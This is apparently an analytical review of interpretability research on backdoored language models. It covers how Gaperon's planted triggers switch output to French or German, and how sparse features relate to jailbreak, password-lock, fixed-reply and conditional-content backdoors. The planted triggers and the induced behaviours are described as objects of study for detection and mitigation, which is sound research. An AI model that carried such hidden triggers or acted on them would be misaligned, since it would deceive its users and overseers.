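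The bottleneck's location also depends on the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues always put the trigger last, so the signal forms at the same position where the model predicts its next word. If more English text followed the trigger, the signal would have to move to a later position, and the experiments don't show what path it would take.

The bottleneck is a crude place to intervene, since corrupting it with either noise or common words can turn the output into nonsense. The researchers did not measure how much ordinary French ability the model loses. Antoun and colleagues later used sparse features to look for narrower edits at the same position.

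### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

The boldest claim in the paper concerns the form the signal takes in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. A probe of this kind computes

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

from the residual stream $h$, with a learned direction $w$ and offset $b$. The probes classified natural French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the last position in those layers still stopped the switch, so something there mattered that the probes could not detect.

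The researchers infer that the signal moves into a subspace orthogonal to the natural French–English direction. They warn that any defense looking for language-like activity in the middle layers would miss it.

Their own follow-up weakens the geometric claim. For each of 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English activation from the French one and checked whether the resulting vectors pointed the same way. The vectors were most closely aligned at layer 1, and their average was a meaningful direction only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers concede that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden from the probes, there is no stable axis for it to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on the patching experiments, which show that a signal exists but not its direction.

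Thirty pairs give a probe only 60 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many boundaries would separate the two languages perfectly. Training finds only one of them, and a signal that is invisible along its $w$ could show up along another. Two random directions in this space also have a typical cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a signal unrelated to French would look nearly orthogonal to it even if the signal took no special detour.

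Work on other models suggests that better French directions may exist. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds stable, roughly linear directions for many pairs of languages, and these also hold for examples not used to estimate them. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, recovered language identity throughout Llama 3.2 1B, including the middle layers. Gaperon might differ from these models, or 30 synthetic sentence pairs, measured only at the last token, might be too few to find a direction that exists.

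The choice of probe also affects the results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several language probes to the same hidden states and found that the probes systematically disagreed. Some probes compare a state with clusters of activations from each language. Others feed it through the model's output head and check the language of the resulting words. A state can lie close to one language's cluster but decode into words from another language.

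It is safer to conclude that probes trained on ordinary French and English text fail to detect this trigger's signal in these layers. Kulumba and colleagues report that shallow nonlinear probes also failed. These failures matter to auditors, but they don't show that every language-based detector would fail.

### Turning the signal into French

Copying the last MLP's output from the triggered run into the corrupted one restores about 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points. In the noise experiments, the median score was about −0.9 with the trigger corrupted and +5.5 with it intact, so 62% corresponds to roughly 4 logits. Layer 17's attention has the next largest effect, at 22%. The researchers attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and nonlinear interactions, but this figure is rough because the effects of separate patches need not add up to 100%.

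This is better evidence for a relay state than the probes are. If the last MLP supplies most of the shift towards French words, then the layers below it carry a signal that will lead to French, but most of the output change $\Delta$ does not yet exist there as French logits.

The trigger's signal could represent either "the trigger is present" or "French comes next". Kulumba and colleagues think the last MLP processes this signal and ordinary French in the same way, which would favor the second reading, at least late in the network.

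The 62% figure also changes little when common words replace the noise. On the 30 prompts the researchers used to compare the two methods, the difference was at most about three points. They did not repeat the test of layer 17's attention with common words, so its unstable 22% figure comes only from runs with noise, which often broke the model.

### Recognition in other models

Trigger effects appear early in Gaperon, but they have been reported in much higher layers of other networks. Bullwinkel and colleagues put a trigger before the user's prompt in Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the attention over layers 12 to 19 of 32. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens attended very little to them, which shows up as two separate triangles on a heatmap. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger in a partly separate pathway. The pattern is weaker for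 the coding backdoor, where the output has to depend on the request as well as the trigger. To measure how little the prompt's tokens attend to the trigger, the researchers average the attention weights from every prompt token to every trigger token, across all heads in the chosen layers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that uses a low average to help identify triggers.

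One of the two triangles is mostly a product of the setup. A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so a trigger placed first has little else to attend to. The real finding is the low attention from the prompt to the trigger, but it doesn't show where the model recognizes the trigger. With a 50-token prompt, the average covers eight layers, 32 heads and 50 positions, or 12,800 sets of attention weights. If one head at the last position put all of its attention on the trigger, the trigger's average share of attention would rise by less than 0.0001, so a crucial transfer of information could easily go unnoticed. The transfer could also happen before layer 12, as it mostly does in Gaperon, and later layers would then have little need to attend to the trigger again.

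Other models show the opposite pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a backdoored BERT sentiment classifier. BERT is an older model whose tokens can attend both forwards and backwards. When the trigger was present, attention concentrated on it, especially in a small set of heads. A backdoor can therefore work whether the model attends heavily to the trigger or largely ignores it, so neither pattern is a general sign of recognition.

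According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer's 2025 study of Qwen2.5-3B found that the backdoor changed attention in later layers. Because the study compared a clean model with a poisoned one, some of those changes may have nothing to do with the trigger. The model could also recognize the trigger early and still show late changes, because once a signal for the trigger is in the residual stream, every head in later layers receives a different input and may attend to different tokens. Finding out which changes matter would take patching or ablation within the poisoned model.

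Khilar's fine-tuned "Quartz ledger:" backdoor is a closer comparison, and it also depended on the first eight of 32 layers. This is consistent with early recognition in a different model with a different kind of behavior, but it doesn't show where the signal goes after those layers.

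## Do the features that detect a trigger also control the behavior?

Corrupting the whole last position stops Gaperon-8B from switching to French, but it can also turn the output into nonsense. Antoun and colleagues tried smaller edits at the same position. They split the activations into thousands of features, picked out the ones that respond to a trigger, and tested whether changing them changes the output language. Many features that detect the trigger almost perfectly had no measurable effect on the behavior.

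### Splitting an activation into features

The tool they used, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations. Given an activation $x$, it computes a much longer list of feature activations $h$, most of which are zero, and then adds up one vector for each active feature:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

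The vector $d_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ writes, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. In the main type of autoencoder that Antoun and colleagues used, called JumpReLU, the function $\sigma$ leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Leaving out a minor term, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(h)$$

where $S(h)$ grows with the number of active features and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that number matters. The hope is that each feature will come to stand for one recognizable thing, though nothing in the loss guarantees it.

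The autoencoders for Gaperon-8B have 32,768 or 131,072 features for activations with 4,096 entries. Antoun and colleagues trained them on three kinds of activation: the residual stream after a layer, the output of a layer's MLP, and the output of its attention heads. They also varied the share of triggered examples in the autoencoders' training text: about 0.02% in the ordinary pretraining mixture, about 1% in an enriched version, and none in a third.

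### Detectors and causal handles

To find features specific to a trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of pretraining text with any triggers removed. The translation requests help screen out features for French or for following instructions.

A feature's recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. Its precision $P$ is the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. The F1 score combines them:

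$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Antoun and colleagues treat a feature as a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it both detects the trigger and has a causal effect on the behavior. A feature counts as a detector if it has a high F1. It counts as causal only if removing it suppresses the triggered switch, or if adding it makes the model switch without the trigger.

For the ablation test, they replaced the activation with its reconstruction, set the chosen features to zero, and measured how far the share of French or German continuations fell. The comparison was with a reconstruction that kept every feature. For steering, they added a feature's vector to English prompts without a trigger:

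$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j$$

Here $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 4, and $m_j$ estimates the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. Both tests used the ten features with the highest F1 scores and 100 prompts of 32 tokens. A language-identification program labeled up to 64 generated tokens.

None of the comparison texts contains a fake or shuffled trigger. A feature could therefore reach an F1 of 1.0 by responding to the end of any odd Latin phrase, including fake or shuffled triggers that leave the model writing in English. A high F1 shows that a feature separates triggered prompts from ordinary text, but not that it computes the gate $g$.

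### Three sites at layer 15

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders trained on the enriched mixture. The best attention, MLP and residual features all detected both triggers with an F1 of 1.0. But only residual features gave much control over French, with a best steering rate of 0.89 and a best ablation drop of 0.79. For attention and MLP features, neither figure exceeded 0.02.

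Those are the best results from several autoencoders, and the best F1, steering rate and drop can each come from a different one. Individual runs are easier to interpret:

| Site | Features | Sparsity label | Target | Best F1 | Steering rate | Rate after reconstruction | Rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 131,072 | L0 = 5 | French | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Residual | 32,768 | L0 = 1 | French | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
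| Residual | 131,072 | L0 = 1 | French | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Residual | 32,768 | L0 = 5 | French | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | excluded |
| Residual | 32,768 | L0 = 1 | German | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Residual | 131,072 | L0 = 1 | German | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The attention feature in the first row detects every triggered prompt, but ablating it along with the other candidates leaves the switch to French intact. In the second row, the same kind of ablation almost eliminates French, and 89% of the continuations are in English. So this second ablation restores the default behavior in most cases rather than just breaking the model.

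The 0.89 result for French steering is less reliable than it appears. It comes from one of four residual autoencoders, and the one with a larger dictionary and the same sparsity label reached only 0.04. Inserting either of the other two was enough to stop the model from switching to French. The confidence interval, 0.81 to 0.94, accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of the best run.

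Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka BatchTopK, a type of autoencoder that fixes the number of active features. At layer 15 its French detectors were again perfect, but the best steering rate was 0.02 and the best drop from suppression was 0.06. The German suppression result held, with a drop of 0.90. Autoencoders for the largest Gaperon, the 24B model, didn't train reliably, so there is no comparable result for it.

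The comparison between sites is also slightly biased against attention and MLP features. The early heads have mostly written the trigger's signal to the residual stream by layer 7, so zeroing a feature in layer 15's attention output leaves the accumulated signal in place. The researchers tested attention and MLP features in this model only at layers 15 and 26. Their results show that these sites can contain detectors with no influence on the behavior, but attention features in layers 3 to 7, where the model assembles the trigger, may still influence it.

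Features that detect something in the input but have little influence on the output are common in other models too. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished input features, which reflect the tokens that activate them, from output features, which raise the probability of particular next tokens. They sampled 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models and found that few scored highly on both measures. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying an output feature for "hair" in a later layer produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

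Input features dominated the first half of these networks, and output features dominated the last third. Features in the middle scored low as both input and output features, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they have intermediate roles. A relay state would play such a role, and a search for features that match the trigger's words or promote French words might miss it.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case in Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onward, the model's activations perfectly separate real places and events from invented ones. One sparse feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model admit ignorance more often. Adding the direction that best separated the two groups made the model invent more answers. For a simpler choice, whether to wrap JSON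 output in code fences, a single direction served for both detection and control. Researchers therefore have to test for each behavior whether the same direction does both.

### Stopping German without being able to start it

Ablating the selected residual features at layer 15 lowers the German rate from 0.92 to zero, but steering with features from the same autoencoder never produces German. In a separate sweep over layers 1 to 31, steering toward German never achieved a rate above 0.01, while steering toward French reached 0.54 at layer 22.

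Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to Gaperon's training data, which is less than 1% German. They argue that removing a feature can disrupt a German response already under way, while adding one vector may be too weak to start a German response to an English prompt.

The reliability of the German trigger counts against this explanation, as it did for the noisy patching results. A stronger objection is that a residual feature in one of the researchers' trigger-free autoencoders produces German on 93% of ordinary prompts at the same layer. That autoencoder learned the feature from the same German-poor mixture, which also counts against the possibility that a shortage of German harmed the autoencoders instead. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) does argue that autoencoders trained only on English represent rarer languages weakly and steer them unreliably.

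The 93% figure also shows that a single direction can start German, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. A better one is that the features chosen for detecting the trigger are not the ones that select the language.

The individual runs give some support to this. In the smaller residual autoencoder from the table, the best French detector and the best German detector are the same feature, number 11807. It is active on every triggered prompt in either language and almost never otherwise, which is consistent with it signaling that one of the planted phrases has just ended. Such a signal can't by itself determine which language the model uses. Removing it could stop the German response if that response depends on it, but adding it would not select German. A coding sleeper agent that needs both the year and a coding request has the same asymmetry.

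The steering formula may also barely test the most specific trigger detectors, because it scales each vector by the feature's highest activation without the trigger. Suppose a French-language feature reaches 20 on ordinary prompts, while a trigger feature reaches only 0.5 on ordinary prompts but 20 on triggered ones. At the highest strength, steering would add 80 units of the French vector but only 2 units of the trigger vector, a tenth of the trigger feature's activation on triggered prompts.

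The results partly fit this concern. The French autoencoder that steered well has a second feature active on every triggered prompt, and about half of that feature's activations occur on ordinary text. The larger autoencoder, which barely steered, has only one strong French detector, which almost never activates on ordinary text. But an attention feature with a precision of 0.21 also failed to steer, so the scaling can't explain every failure. Arad and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling by the strongest feature active on the current prompt. Repeating the German test with that scale, or with the values seen in triggered runs, would be fairer.

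In backdoors unrelated to language, a feature can also suppress the behavior without being able to induce it, or the reverse. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B and steered the model with five sparse features that recur across them. In one backdoor, the trigger "BadMagic" makes the model reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Subtracting feature F3459 reduced this backdoor's attack success rate by 100%, but adding it produced the reply on only 1% of clean prompts. In another backdoor, which makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, subtracting the same feature had no effect, but adding it induced the wrong label on 89% of clean prompts.

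A shortage of training data can't explain the first result, since any capable English model can write that sentence. But the tests differ slightly from Gaperon's because Mahmoud and colleagues subtract a feature's direction at a chosen strength, which can push an activation past the point where the feature is absent. The 89% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the sentiment backdoor only has to produce one of two labels.

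A feature can also induce the behavior without being necessary for it. In the small Gaperon model, one group of layer-8 autoencoders contained a feature that steered 98% of ordinary prompts into French, but no valid ablation in the group lowered the triggered rate by more than 0.05. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) likewise shifts a Gemma model's output language with one sparse feature. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changes the output language across several model families, but removing the direction doesn't fully erase language identity. A model may have several representations of French, each able to start French output, so the trigger can still work after one is removed.

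Steering a feature can therefore make the model write French even if the trigger doesn't use that feature. A successful ablation is better evidence that the trigger uses the feature, but it doesn't show whether the feature belongs to recognition or execution. Antoun and colleagues ablated features only on triggered prompts, so they didn't measure whether the model could still write French when asked. Removing feature 11807 probably wouldn't affect that ability, since the feature is almost never active on ordinary French text or translation requests. Removing a set of ten features might, because a feature needed an F1 of only 0.05 to be eligible.

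### A trace of French in the last layer

At layer 31, the last in the 8B model, the best French detector is active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations occur on those prompts, for an F1 of 0.32. Its vector mostly promotes common French function words. Steering with the three selected features never raised the French rate above 0.03, and ablating all three changed the rate from 0.71 to 0.77.

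A cheaper measure of influence gave a different answer. Gradient attribution estimates what would happen if a researcher removed a feature, using the slope of the output score:

$$A_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

The score $M$ is the sum of the logits for a set of French tokens minus the sum for a set of English tokens. Two of the three features ranked among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. The contradiction arises partly because an all-or-nothing score, such as the French rate, hides small contributions to the logits.

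Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made. This fits the account in which the last MLP turns the trigger's signal into French. But corrupting the whole vector at layer 31 does stop the switch, so the three features are probably small parts of a French output distributed over many directions.

### Autoencoders that never saw a trigger

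An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers. At layer 15, these autoencoders still had features that detected the triggers, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French in attention and 0.91 for German in an MLP. Steering with residual features produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts and German on 93%. However, the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, so the search wasn't fully blind.

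Just inserting the autoencoders used for those two steering results nearly eliminated the triggered switch, before any features were removed. The French rate fell to 16% and the German rate to zero, so these runs can't show whether the trigger works through the features that steer so well.

An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct ordinary English, French and German text can apparently discard the signal that a trigger relies on. This suggests that the signal uses directions that ordinary text mostly doesn't use, which fits the failure of French–English probes in the middle layers. The evidence is weak, though, because some autoencoders trained on the enriched mixture also lost the switch. One of these had a residual-stream feature that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0, yet the autoencoder's reconstruction still lowered the French rate to zero. So even in the residual stream,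 a feature can detect the trigger perfectly without carrying the information that later layers depend on.

The results reverse at layer 26. Trigger-free autoencoders detected the trigger poorly there, with a best French F1 of 0.17, but ablating residual features lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. By that depth, part of the trigger's effect may pass through features that the model uses for ordinary language.

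### Does one active feature carry the signal?

The best residual autoencoders are labeled "L0 = 1", where L0 normally means the average number of features active per token. Taken literally, the label would mean that one feature per token preserves the French switch at 0.82 and the German switch at 0.92. Each rebuilt activation would be $b_{\text{dec}} + h_j d_j$, with a single feature term, and the relay state at layer 15 would have to fit along one direction for each active feature. That would be strong evidence for a low-rank signal.

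But the label probably refers to the penalty weight $\lambda$. In the best French run, two features are each active on every triggered prompt, so more than one feature is active at a time. The residual autoencoders labeled "L0 = 5" also preserved the switch far less well, with French rates of zero and German rates of 0.11 and 0.33. Five active features should reconstruct an activation better than one, but a penalty five times as strong would leave fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

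Antoun and colleagues used a library whose documentation, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a setting called "l0_coefficient" as the weight of the sparsity penalty. The documentation's example uses the same threshold, bandwidth and auxiliary penalty as the Gaperon runs. In ALMAnaCH's *Gaperon Scope*, the public release of the 8B autoencoders, a sample folder name lists "l0_1.0" among the other training settings. This also suggests that 1.0 is the weight of the penalty rather than the number of active features. The rates of 0.82 and 0.92 therefore show that the active features together keep enough of the signal, but not that one feature does.

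Ablating features one at a time gives better evidence about how concentrated the signal is. Removing the best single feature accounted for 0.67 of the 0.79 drop in French and 0.90 of the 0.92 drop in German. So at this layer, the switch depends heavily on one direction in each case. The failure to induce German is a reason to suspect that the behavior also needs other parts of the signal.

A sparse feature also may not correspond to one variable in the network. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. When they allowed an average of 1.8 active features instead of the correct 2, the learned features absorbed parts of other features that tended to occur with them. Training under such a limit favors these mixed features because they reconstruct the data better. In a larger test, an autoencoder with mixed features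 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the true features and the same limit had an error of 4.88.

"The trigger is present" and "French comes next" almost always occur together at the end of the French trigger, so an autoencoder under strong pressure to be sparse may merge them into one feature. The French feature that steered at 0.89 may be such a mixture. It would then look like a single state that both detects the trigger and starts the behavior, even if the model represents the two separately.

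## Does the triggered behavior run on machinery the model already had?

According to the reuse hypothesis, backdoor training teaches a model only to recognize the trigger, and the model executes the policy using abilities it already has. Gaperon, for example, learned French from ordinary French text, and 25,600 poisoned samples would have been far too few to teach it the language.

The language switch almost certainly uses some existing machinery, since the French that follows the trigger has to come from the model's knowledge of French. A stronger claim is that it also uses the model's existing mechanism for selecting a language. On ordinary text, some part of the network detects that the text so far is French and keeps the next words French. The trigger could activate that mechanism, or it could produce French words by a separate route.

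### Shared heads in Gaperon

Lasnier and colleagues tested the stronger form in all three sizes of Gaperon. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used these texts to compare real triggers with the ten fake ones, and contexts in English with contexts in the continuation's language.

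In both comparisons, they replaced one attention head's output in the corrupt run with its average over all the clean runs. Averaging removes whatever is particular to one passage. The score was the resulting change in the log-probability of the continuation's first token $y$:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupt})$$

They kept the ten heads with the largest scores from each comparison and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two sets. With $X$ shared heads,

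$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across sizes and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8B model, five heads were the same for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, giving an index below 0.01.

This baseline is too easy to beat, because the heads with a large effect on the next token are mostly in the upper layers. If only 50 heads could noticeably change the score, two random sets of ten drawn from those 50 would share two heads on average. Sharing five or six would still be striking, but sharing three would not.

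The control languages provide better evidence. Gaperon has no Italian or Spanish trigger, yet it relies on many of the same heads for those languages as for French and German, so the heads are unlikely to be a product of the poisoning. The two triggers also share three heads in the smallest model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B. Antoun and colleagues saw a similar increase in shared sparse features. No feature in the smallest model detected both triggers well, while the 8B model had such features in 13 of 27 eligible layers.

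A shared head could still do different things in the two situations. Lasnier and colleagues therefore took the head with the greatest overlap at each model size and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Between different languages, it was closer to zero. For French in the 8B model, the similarity was 0.37, so the head pushes in a similar direction in both cases, but only about 14% of the squared length of one output lies along the other ($0.37^2 \approx 0.14$).

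The overlapping heads probably help execute the triggered behavior. Ranking heads by their individual effects favors a few strong heads near the output over the many weak early heads that gather information about the trigger at the last token. In the 8B model, the trigger's representation forms within the first 7.5–12.5% of the network's depth, while most of the top trigger heads are in the upper third. In the 24B model, it forms within the first four to seven layers. The German trigger in the smallest model is an exception, because its representation first appears at an intermediate token and reaches the last token only around layer 12. Otherwise, the pattern fits the reuse hypothesis, with an early stage that handles the trigger and a late stage that is also used for ordinary language.

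### Removing the shared heads

To test whether the trigger depends on the overlapping heads, Lasnier and colleagues ablated them, ablated equally many random heads for comparison, and measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token of a text. For German, ablating the overlapping heads raised perplexity by 0.2 to 50 more than ablating random heads, depending on the model, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, perplexity hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models trained on so much French that they developed redundant routes to it.

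The German result shows that the heads matter for German, but it is weaker evidence about the trigger. The model reads the correct continuation, so after a few German words it can identify the language without the trigger. If an ablation made the first of 50 tokens twenty times less probable and left the other 49 unchanged, perplexity would rise by a factor of only $20^{1/50} \approx 1.06$, even though the trigger had largely stopped working. So the French heads may matter at the moment of the switch despite the null result. Counting how many triggered prompts still switch would be a better test.

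### Do the late heads contribute?

Kulumba and colleagues concluded that no component in layers 8 to 30 of the 8B model contributes positively to the French signal. Yet Lasnier and colleagues found that head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30 were influential in the same model, both with the trigger and in ordinary French. The two teams measured different things:

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
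|---|---|---|
| Untriggered run | A fake Latin trigger | Noise or common words in place of the trigger |
| Inserted activation | The head's average over all triggered runs | The activation from the same prompt's triggered run |
| Parts patched | Individual heads throughout the model | Individual heads in layers 3–6, whole attention layers and MLPs elsewhere |
| Score | Log-probability of one French token | Average French logit minus average English logit, as a share of the full effect |

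The third row alone could explain the disagreement. Kulumba and colleagues never patched the late heads one at a time. An attention layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its 32 heads, so other heads in layer 27 could cancel a positive contribution from head 17.

A small effect can also look large on one score and small on the other. Suppose a late head adds 0.2 to the logit of every French word. When French is unlikely, this raises the log-probability of a French token by almost 0.2, which might be enough to put the head in the top ten. In the noise experiments, the full effect was about 6.4 logits, so the same head would have a recovery of only 3%. Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap index ignores the size of the effects.

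The mismatch that may explain the negative effects of the middle-layer MLPs could just as well add noise that hides small positive effects of attention.

The studies agree on other points. Lasnier and colleagues found that head 26 in layer 17 is influential for both triggers, and Kulumba and colleagues found their 22% attention effect in the same layer. Kulumba and colleagues also blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in the late layers without weakening the switch, which fits the small effect of ablating the shared French heads. The late heads may be able to push the output towards French without being necessary for the switch.

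To settle this, researchers could patch every head in every layer on the same prompts, using fake triggers, and report both scores for both kinds of inserted activation. If the measurements caused the disagreement, the late heads should show small positive recoveries that don't appear when researchers patch a whole layer. Path patching from those heads into the last MLP would show whether they produce French through it or directly. Ablating all three heads together and counting the remaining switches would show whether the trigger depends on them.

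### Five features in six kinds of backdoor

Backdoors with other behaviors may reuse different machinery, or none. Mahmoud and colleagues studied six behaviors: answering harmful requests (a jailbreak), refusing harmless ones, refusing to work without a password, replying "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", misjudging the sentiment of a text, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. They planted most of these by fine-tuning small adapters. They made two versions of the sentiment backdoor, one with adapters and one with BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly.

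They looked for the machinery by model diffing. They ran the original model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts, and calculated how much the average activation of each sparse feature $i$ differed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{original}}\right]$$

For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten features that shifted most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. The researchers then subtracted each feature's direction on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage by which subtraction reduced ASR, and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which addition produced the behavior. The first three columns are the backdoors used to choose the features.

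| Feature | Jailbreak | Fixed reply | Password lock | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
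| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Five recurring features out of about 65,000 is far more than chance would produce, but fine-tuning alone might explain some of them. Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on them, and the rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. Mahmoud and colleagues compare each backdoored model with the original, so a feature that shifts under any similar fine-tuning would look like a shared backdoor feature. Comparing each backdoored model with a harmless fine-tune that has the same adapters would remove such features.

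The method also favors finding reuse. The researchers used existing autoencoders made for the original models, so the features describe directions those models already used. If a backdoor created a new direction, most of it would end up in the reconstruction error and would not appear in a list of features.

Their training experiment avoids part of this problem. They fine-tuned models on the backdoor data again while removing the shared features' directions from the activations, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, ASR fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak and from 100% to 0% for the fixed reply. Thousands of other directions were still available, but the models apparently didn't learn a good alternative during training. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control. The method failed in some cases, such as the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B,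 where ASR only fell from 32% to 29%.

### Which step do the shared features belong to?

A relay state should pass both tests, but none of the five features does so for every backdoor. F25828 comes closest in the fixed-reply model, with 97% and 98% on the two tests. The original model would not normally answer arbitrary questions with that fixed sentence, so adding the feature must activate a link that fine-tuning created. In the jailbreak and country models, subtracting F25828 removes most of the behavior, but adding it has almost no effect.

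The fine-tuned sentiment backdoor shows the opposite pattern. All five features induce the wrong label on 65–91% of clean prompts, but four of them have little or no effect when subtracted. Because there are only two labels, these four features can probably change the output without carrying the trigger's signal.

The password lock is the most informative case because its trigger restores normal behavior. Without the password, the model refuses to answer. Subtracting the features never undoes the password's effect, so they can't simply represent the trigger's presence. Adding four of them unlocks the model on 83–100% of prompts. The same four also make the jailbreak model comply with harmful requests on 44–72% of clean prompts, while F25828 has almost no effect in either model. The simplest explanation is that the four features promote compliance, which a chat model needs anyway and which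 is part of policy execution.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model into a different mode of behavior, and that in the password case they control compliance. But compliance doesn't explain why subtracting F3459 or F59906 completely stops the fixed reply, so the five features may not all have the same role.

Diffing on triggered prompts can't tell recognition and execution apart, because the backdoored model does both on those prompts and the original model does neither. If the contributions add up, the measured shift is

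$$\Delta_i = c_i + r_i + e_i$$

where $c_i$ is the general effect of fine-tuning, $r_i$ comes from recognition and $e_i$ from execution. Comparing the two models on clean prompts as well, and subtracting that difference, would remove $c_i$ but leave $r_i + e_i$.

To separate recognizing the trigger from writing the reply, researchers need prompts on which only one of the two happens. For the model backdoored to reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", they could leave out the trigger and ask it to write that sentence. A feature that is active on triggered prompts but inactive on this one may be involved in recognizing the trigger. If subtracting the feature stops the triggered reply but not the requested one, the feature acts before the machinery that writes the sentence.

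Another test is to add the features to the original model. If a feature makes that model comply with harmful requests, it works through machinery the model already had. If it has an effect only in the backdoored model, it depends on something that backdoor training added.

### The same behavior, planted two ways

The two sentiment backdoors allow a rough version of this last test, because both produce the same kind of error. Adding the shared features produces the wrong label on 65–91% of clean prompts in the fine-tuned model but only 10–30% in the edited one. If these features acted directly on the machinery that chooses a sentiment label, the rates should be about equal.

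Mahmoud and colleagues also steered both models with a direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers, and it produced the wrong label on every clean prompt in both. The edited model's labels therefore aren't harder to change in general, so the five features seem to depend partly on connections that fine-tuning creates and weight editing mostly doesn't. Classifiers built on shared features also barely beat chance at detecting the edited backdoor's trigger, with an AUROC of 0.52. The researchers conclude that edited backdoors only partly use the shared features.

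Backdoors can reuse a model's existing abilities without having any features in common. In another test, Qwen3-8B was trained on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content and earlier years to dishes from other countries. When a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favored Mossad. The five shared features weren't strongly active, and intervening on them didn't reliably stop this behavior. Two other features, specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, did control it. The backdoor apparently used the model's existing knowledge of Israel.

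### Does an anti-refusal trigger switch off refusal?

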